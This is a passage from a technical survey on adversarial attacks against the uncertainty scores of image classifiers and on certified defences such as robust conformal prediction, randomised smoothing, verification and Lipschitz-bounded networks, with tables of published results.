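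| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Mean span (nats) | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 40% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 20% |
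| ImageNet | Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.6% | 1.797 | 26% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | 33% |

Ledda and colleagues found only a slight tendency for more robust classifiers to have smaller spans. The WideResNet-28-10 in the table had the largest span on CIFAR-10, although it resisted label changes better than the ResNet-50. The smallest span of all, 0.149, came from a network whose gradients are known to mislead attacks, so Ledda and colleagues mark that result as unreliable.

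The comparison includes no ordinary classifiers, so it shows how much robust models differ from each other but not how much adversarial training reduced the span. Only two of the 23 models used adversarial training on the original dataset alone. These were the two ResNet-50 networks in the table, which had the largest span on ImageNet and the second largest on CIFAR-10. The smaller spans of other models may be due in large part to extra data, data augmentation or other changes to training.

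Most of the classifiers were underconfident, as the theory predicts. The ResNet-18 in the table is an extreme case. Its calibration results imply an average confidence of about 47% on clean images, although it was right about 86% of the time. Its small span may partly reflect this underconfidence. A network that gave every image the same probabilities would have a span of zero and a useless uncertainty score.

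A test with outliers measures usefulness more directly. Ledda and colleagues tested six WideResNet classifiers on a mix of 8,000 CIFAR-10 images and 800 outliers, and lowered the entropy of the outliers with an attack budget of 8/255. When the outliers came from ten unfamiliar classes in CIFAR-100, the attack reduced the AUROC of five classifiers from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The AUROC of the sixth, which had the largest span, fell from 0.84 to 0.35.

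With MNIST digits as outliers, the same five networks scored between 0.60 and 0.78 without an attack and between 0.54 and 0.75 with one. The attack did less damage, but the scores were poor even without it, given how little a handwritten digit resembles a photograph of a car or a horse. The sixth network scored much higher, with 0.94 before the attack and 0.91 after it.

Ledda and colleagues count the results as evidence of robustness because the detectors did not fail completely. They say that on undefended models, even a small attack budget can make outliers look more certain than any genuine input. The defended detectors do better, but an AUROC of 0.65 is still too low for them to be much use. The attacker also altered only the outliers, whereas Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered the familiar images too in their hardest test.

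### The disagreement with Galil and El-Yaniv

Galil and El-Yaniv had reached a less favourable conclusion about adversarial training. They compared an ordinary EfficientNetB0 with one trained by AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial examples to improve recognition of ordinary images. The table gives the average error over all coverages, in per cent.

| Attacker's access and budget | Ordinary training | AdvProp |
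|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Full access, 0.0005 | 29.2 | 14.5 |
| Full access, 0.005 | 55.3 | 57.0 |
| Labels only, 0.005 | 18.5 | 12.7 |
| Labels only, 0.05 | 30.1 | 29.6 |

Galil and El-Yaniv saw no significant gain in robustness from adversarial training. In their table, AdvProp did halve the average error at the smallest budget, but the advantage disappeared at the largest budget for each kind of attacker. They suggest that ordinary adversarial training concentrates on changes large enough to cross a decision boundary, whereas their attack needs much smaller ones.

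The two studies may not contradict each other. AdvProp is a weak test of adversarial training because it was not designed to produce the most robust classifier. The span and the ranking are also different measures. An attacker who can change each image's entropy only slightly can still reverse the order of a right and a wrong answer if their scores were close. Ledda and colleagues did not measure how well the RobustBench models rank right and wrong answers under attack, so the effect of strong adversarial training on the third aim is uncertain.

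### Results on segmentation

Ledda and colleagues also tested two segmentation networks on Pascal-VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 21 classes, including the background. They averaged the entropy over all pixels and attacked each image with a budget of 8/255.

The undefended network had a mean span of 2.64 nats out of a possible 3.04. Over-confidence attacks reduced its uncertainty to zero, and under-confidence attacks raised it above 2.5 nats on almost every image. The adversarially trained network had a mean span of only 0.25 nats.

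This is the largest difference in the paper, but the two networks had different architectures. The undefended one was a fully convolutional network from a standard software library, while the robust one combined a more recent ConvNeXt backbone with a different decoder. Adversarial training probably accounts for much of the gap, but a fair test would train the same network with and without it.

Ledda and colleagues could not always force the robust network to assign the whole map to one class. Failed attempts raised the uncertainty instead of lowering it, so they combined this attack with one that reinforced the predicted labels. On some images, under-confidence attacks raised the uncertainty without changing the predicted map.

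### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The ordinary ResNet50 in Galil and El-Yaniv's experiments classified 76.0% of ImageNet images correctly, while the three adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks in Ledda and colleagues' comparison classified between 55.6% and 64.0% correctly. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet18 had an accuracy of 95.0%, and three robust versions had accuracies between 80.2% and 85.7%. Larger networks and extra training data can recover much of the loss. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier had a clean accuracy of 93.3%.

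Training also takes much longer, because the defender has to attack every batch of images before learning from it. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, a batch needs about 11 forward and backward passes instead of one.

Because of this loss of confidence, a selective prediction threshold chosen for an ordinary network might reject most clean inputs when used with a robust one, so the defender would have to choose a new threshold. If the robust network also separates right answers from wrong ones less clearly, no threshold will fully restore the previous balance between accuracy and coverage.

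A defender can also train against attacks on the uncertainty score. Ledda and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper proposing such defences, *Calibration Attack* by Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024). One of its defences trains the network on inputs altered to make its confidence as misleading as possible. Galil and El-Yaniv had suggested similar training with either their own attack or a range of smaller budgets. Sournac's evidential adversarial training also trains for robustness and uncertainty together. Such methods address the small changes that ordinary adversarial training may miss, but they still depend on the training attacks resembling those the system will face.

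## Prediction sets and confidence bounds that hold under attack

A proof that covers every change within a budget holds for any attack that stays within it, so defenders don't have to guess which attacks a system will face. GOOD and ProoD provide such proofs for out-of-distribution detectors. For classifiers, most of the work builds on conformal prediction, which expresses uncertainty as a set of labels instead of a score. The set should contain one label for a clear image and several for an ambiguous one.

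### How conformal prediction builds a set

The defender first sets aside a calibration set of labelled images that the classifier did not train on. Each image gets a score for its correct label, commonly $S(x, y) = 1 - p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $y$ for image $x$. A high score means that the classifier gave the correct label a low probability.

Suppose the defender has 99 calibration images and wants the set to contain the correct label 90% of the time. The threshold is then the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. In general, with $n$ images and a target of $1 - \alpha$, the threshold's rank is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. The prediction set for a new image contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, the set includes any label with a probability of at least 0.20. A prediction of 0.55 for cat, 0.30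 for dog, 0.10 for fox and 0.05 for deer therefore gives a set of cat and dog.

The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score for the correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The set contains the correct label if that rank is 90 or lower, which happens at least 90% of the time. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, although a poor one will produce larger sets. The images do have to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of the 100 is equally likely.

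An attack at test time breaks this assumption, because the attacker raises the new image's score while the calibration scores stay the same. If the attack lowers the probability of cat from 0.55 to 0.01, the score for cat becomes 0.99 and the set no longer contains it. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) used PGD attacks to measure the effect on coverage, here the share of prediction sets that contain the true label. With a target of 90%, coverage fell to 27.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.2% on CIFAR-100 under an $L_2$ budget of 0.125, and to 38.0% on ImageNet under a budget of 0.25.

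### Raising the threshold

To restore the guarantee, the defender needs to know how far an attack can raise the score. Gendler and colleagues found a limit with randomised smoothing, which averages a model's output over many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) had proved a tight $L_2$ guarantee for classifiers smoothed in this way. The smoothed score is

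$$\tilde S(x, y) = \Phi^{-1}\left(\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[S(x + v, y)\right]\right)$$

where $v$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts the average score to the scale of a standard normal distribution. For example, an average of 0.90 becomes 1.28.

An attack of $L_2$ size $\epsilon$ can change $\tilde S$ by at most $\epsilon/\sigma$. If the attack is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the original and attacked images overlap heavily, so their average scores cannot differ much. The defender calibrates on clean images and then adds $\epsilon/\sigma$ to the threshold. If the clean image's score was below the old threshold, the attacked image's score must be below the new one.

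With $\epsilon = 0.125$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the threshold rises by 0.5 on the normal scale. A threshold of 1.28 becomes 1.78, which corresponds to an average score of 0.96. A label then enters the set if its average probability is at least about 4%, instead of 10%. More noise reduces $\epsilon/\sigma$ but makes the images harder to classify. Gendler and colleagues found that $\sigma = 2\epsilon$ worked well, provided the classifier was trained on noisy images.

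With the higher threshold, coverage under attack was slightly above 90% on all three datasets. Most of the improvement came from smoothing and training on noise, which had already brought coverage to between 86.8% and 88.1%, even though the attack was a version of PGD designed for smoothed classifiers. The higher threshold added the rest and, in theory, also protects against attacks that nobody has tried.

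### Accounting for sampling error

No one can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so Gendler and colleagues estimated it from 256 noisy copies of each image, or 64 on ImageNet. They did not account for the error in the estimate. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that this omission invalidates the guarantee in practice, although the method had worked well in experiments.

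Bounding the error separately for every calibration image would not solve the problem. If each of 10,000 bounds held independently with probability 0.999, the probability that all of them held would be about 0.00005. Yan and colleagues instead use the estimate itself as the score. Since the calibration images and the clean version of the test image get their estimates in the same way, the counting argument still works. Only the effect of the attack on the test image's estimate then needs a bound. With $N$ noisy copies, a label enters the set if

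$$\hat S(x', y) - b \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat q + b) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right), \qquad b = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln \beta}{2N}}$$

Here $\hat S$ is the estimated average score of the received image $x'$, $\hat q$ is the threshold from the calibration set, and $\beta$ is the failure probability of each of two error bounds. The defender raises the coverage target by $2\beta$ to allow for both possible failures.

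The correction can enlarge a prediction set until it includes every label, which guarantees that it contains the correct one but makes it useless. With $\beta = 0.001$ and $N = 256$, $b$ is about 0.116. If $\hat q$ is 0.90, then $\hat q + b$ exceeds 1, the highest possible score, so every label enters the set. With 10,000 copies, $b$ falls to 0.019, but labels with an average score up to 0.99 still enter. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the corrected method returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

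Yan and colleagues made the sets smaller by transforming the score before smoothing. They ranked each score against those of 500 held-out images, then applied a steep S-shaped function that pushed most values close to 0 or 1. Few scores then lay just above the threshold, so raising it added fewer labels. The average set shrank to 2.29 labels on CIFAR-10 and 26.1 on CIFAR-100. Training the network specifically for the whole procedure reduced the CIFAR-100 average to 18.3. On ImageNet, the transformation and a tighter error bound together gave an average of 59.1 labels. Using 4,096 noisy copies instead of 256 reduced the CIFAR-10 average to 1.82.

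### Bounds from network verification

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses a verifier instead of random noise. A verifier is a program that computes bounds on a network's output over all inputs within a budget. Interval bound propagation, which GOOD uses, is a simple example. The verifiers in the paper's experiments compute tighter bounds but take longer.

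The defender can run the verifier at test time. The clean original must lie within the attack budget of the received image, so the verifier computes an upper bound on each label's probability across that region. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 on one minus the probability, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.20 to enter the set. If the received image gives cat a probability of 0.12, an ordinary set would exclude cat, but the robust set includes it if the verifier cannot rule out a probability of 0.25 nearby.

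Alternatively, the defender can run the verifier on the calibration images and calibrate with the worst score that an attack could give each correct label. This raises the threshold, and each test image then needs only one ordinary run of the network. But the defender must recalibrate to change the budget.

The table gives coverage and average set size under PGD, with a coverage target of 90%. The $L_2$ budget was 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on the other two datasets. TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

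| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8%, 1.72 labels | 89.0%, 6.70 labels | 88.6%, 38.2 labels |
| Smoothing with correction | 100%, 10 labels | 100%, 100 labels | 100%, 200 labels |
| Smoothing with correction and transformed score | 98.3%, 8.36 labels | 92.5%, 26.4 labels | 93.1%, 90.6 labels |
| Verification at test time | 98.6%, 4.45 labels | 97.1%, 22.5 labels | 95.8%, 72.5 labels |
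| Verification at calibration | 99.5%, 5.02 labels | 98.3%, 23.7 labels | 96.5%, 77.8 labels |

Verification gave smaller sets than smoothing, but the attacks were so weak that ordinary conformal prediction lost only one or two percentage points of coverage. Verification recovered that coverage with sets about two to three times as large as those from ordinary conformal prediction. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an $L_2$ budget of 0.03 lets an attacker change at most 58 of the 3,072 values in an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image, each by a single step. Jeary and colleagues also tested an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.001, which is less than one step, so saving the image in 8-bit format would remove the attack.

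The comparison may also be unfair to smoothing, because Jeary and colleagues do not mention training their networks on noisy images. Yan and colleagues used networks trained that way and got sets averaging 2.29 labels on CIFAR-10, at a budget four times as large.

Verification also supports several norms, whereas the smoothing methods of the time were limited to $L_2$, and it works for models that predict a number. In one simulated game, FGSM with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.04 reduced the coverage of ordinary prediction intervals to 74.5%, below the 90% target. Test-time verification kept coverage at 98.5%, but its intervals were about 74% longer.

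Computing the bounds took about 0.5 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for the larger CIFAR-100 network, compared with 0.09 seconds for smoothing. A faster verifier with looser bounds took 0.2 seconds on TinyImageNet. For large networks, Jeary and colleagues expect exact verification to be infeasible and approximate bounds to be too loose.

### Fewer runs of the model

Later smoothing methods aimed to produce small prediction sets from fewer noisy copies of each image. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) introduced CAS, which uses the whole distribution of the copies' scores instead of only their average. This gives tighter bounds, but once they are corrected for sampling error, the sets grow quickly if there are fewer than about 2,000 copies. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced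 the number of copies needed to about 150 on CIFAR-10.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method, BinCP, marks a label as pass or fail on each noisy copy of the input, depending on whether the classifier's score for that label meets a threshold. The prediction set includes the label if it passes on at least a share $p$ of the copies. For images, they fix $p$ at 0.6 and choose the threshold so that the set includes the correct label for 90% of clean calibration images.

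An attack of size $\epsilon$ can lower the share of passes from $p$ to no less than

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $p = 0.6$, $\epsilon = 0.125$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the bound is 0.40. The robust set therefore contains every label that passes on at least 40% of the noisy copies, with an allowance for sampling error. The bound is the same for every calibration and test image, so the defender computes it only once. Yes-or-no results also allow tighter estimates of the sampling error, so fewer copies are enough.

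BinCP gave smaller sets than CAS on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With 2,000 copies and a 90% target, CAS returned all 1,000 ImageNet labels after correction, so Zargarbashi and Bojchevski compared the methods mainly at 85%. With the same small number of copies, BinCP's sets were also half the size of those from verification. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski still consider 150 runs per image a lot of computation. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) argues that a single noisy copy can be enough.

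In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) compute robust prediction sets without noisy copies of the input. A function has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ if changing its input by a distance $\epsilon$ never changes its output by more than $L\epsilon$. Ordinary networks usually have a very large constant or one that is hard to compute, so they use networks designed to keep it at 1. A single run then gives both the score and a limit on how far an attack could have moved it. They report smaller prediction sets than earlier methods, including on ImageNet, with hardly any extra computation. But a defender who already has an ordinary network would probably have to replace it to get useful bounds.

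| Method | Model runs per test image | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Gendler and colleagues | 256, or 64 on ImageNet | Guarantee ignores sampling error |
| Yan and colleagues | 256 in the main tests | Needs a transformed score to avoid sets of all labels |
| *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* | About 2,000 | Sets grow quickly with fewer runs |
| Zargarbashi and Bojchevski | About 150 on CIFAR-10 | Still many runs for real-time use |
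| Jeary and colleagues, verifying at calibration | 1 | Verifier must be able to handle the network |
| Massena and colleagues | 1 | Network needs a known Lipschitz bound |

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also aims to reduce computation, and proposes doing so with "proxy certificates" whose guarantees hold on average.

A defender may prefer to keep the small ordinary sets and find out how much coverage an attack could remove. Gendler and colleagues offered a theorem for this, but Massena and colleagues found a mistake in it. Gendler and colleagues calculate the worst-case coverage from the calibration scores, then treat it as if it had been fixed in advance. The mistake does not affect their guarantee for sets with a raised threshold. Massena and colleagues correct the theorem by using a second set of held-out images. They count how often the correct label would stay in the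 set under the worst possible attack, and subtract a margin for chance. Their result holds for all attack budgets at once.

### Attacks on the size of the set

An attacker can also make the sets too large to be useful, which is the conformal version of an under-confidence attack. If an attack expands a set from two labels to eight, the set may still contain the correct label, so the coverage guarantee is intact, but a person using the system learns much less from it.

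In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025), Bao, Dang and colleagues designed an attack, OPSA, to make prediction sets less informative at any chosen coverage level. They also used it in adversarial training, so that the network learns to keep its sets small under attack. This training complements a robust guarantee, which limits how often sets miss the correct label but not how large they become.

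### Scores that an attacker cannot move

Norm budgets do not suit tabular data. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) instead restricts what the score can depend on. A record's attack orbit can be understood as all the versions of it that an attacker could produce. If the score is the same for all of them, the attacker cannot change it, and the defender need not raise the threshold. The guarantee is then exact, whereas other robust methods rely on bounds that may be loose.

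Suppose an attacker can pad network packets but cannot reduce the number of machines an infected device contacts. Padding would not affect a score based only on the number of machines. Removing the features that the attacker edits directly is not always enough, because changing one feature can alter others, as it did in the phishing experiments. The 2026 paper includes an automated way to construct the score without knowing these dependencies in advance, and tests it on three intrusion-detection benchmarks. Such a score discards information, which may make the prediction sets larger.

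### Using prediction sets to reject inputs

A robust prediction set does not indicate whether an input has been attacked, because an attacked image may get a set with one label and a clean but ambiguous image may get five. The guarantee holds on average, so with a 90% target, up to one attacked image in ten may get a set that omits the correct label.

The average can also hide large differences. If ten classes are equally common, a system could meet the target even if its prediction sets always omit the correct label for one class. The guarantee assumes that the clean images are a random sample, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who can test images in advance and submit only those whose sets omit the correct label.

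A defender could still use the sets for selective prediction by answering only when the set contains one label. An answer is wrong only if the set misses the correct label, so under any attack within the budget, the system answers at most 10% of all inputs wrongly. The error rate among the answers can be higher: if the system answers only 20% of attacked inputs, half of those answers could be wrong. Tramèr's reduction implies that if such a system also answered most clean inputs correctly, a classifier robust at half the budget would have to exist.

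The budget may be too small for the attacks a system faces. An $L_\infty$ attack of 8/255, common in tests on CIFAR-10, can move an image by an $L_2$ distance of up to 1.74, which is 14 times the budget in Gendler and colleagues' experiments. Covering that distance with $\sigma = 0.25$ would require raising the threshold by about 7 on the normal scale, and the prediction set would then include practically every label.

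### Certified confidence and calibration

Smoothing can also guarantee limits on an ordinary confidence score, a use that Zargarbashi and Bojchevski attribute to Kumar and colleagues (2020). If $g$ is the average probability of a class over noisy copies of the clean input, the same average for the attacked input, $g'$, satisfies

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(g) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) \le g' \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(g) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

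*COLEP* (2024), a method that adds logical reasoning to conformal prediction, uses the bound in this form. With $\epsilon/\sigma = 0.5$, a confidence of 0.90 stays between 0.78 and 0.96 under attack. Any other class has a confidence of at most 0.10 before the attack and at most 0.22 after it, so the predicted label cannot change.

A defender can use this bound to set a rejection threshold. Suppose the system should never accept an input whose clean confidence was below 0.80. A threshold of 0.91 guarantees this for every attack within the budget, apart from sampling error, but the system will also reject clean inputs with confidence between 0.80 and 0.91. The bound only limits how far an attack can move the score, so it gives no protection if the network was already confident and wrong. It also gives no protection against outliers that the network classifies confidently, which need a defence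 such as GOOD or ProoD.

Emde and colleagues (2025) study calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 90% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.90 are correct. Galil and El-Yaniv showed that an attacker can disrupt calibration without changing any predicted labels. Bounds on each prediction's confidence under attack also limit the total damage to calibration.

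The Brier score, one measure of such damage, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.90 and 90 are right, its Brier score is 0.09. With $\epsilon/\sigma = 0.5$, an attacker can at most lower the confidence in the right answers to 0.78 and raise the confidence in the wrong ones to 0.96, which increases the score to about 0.135. With four times the budget and the same noise, confidence in a right answer could fall to 0.24, and the bound would no longer rule out a change of label.
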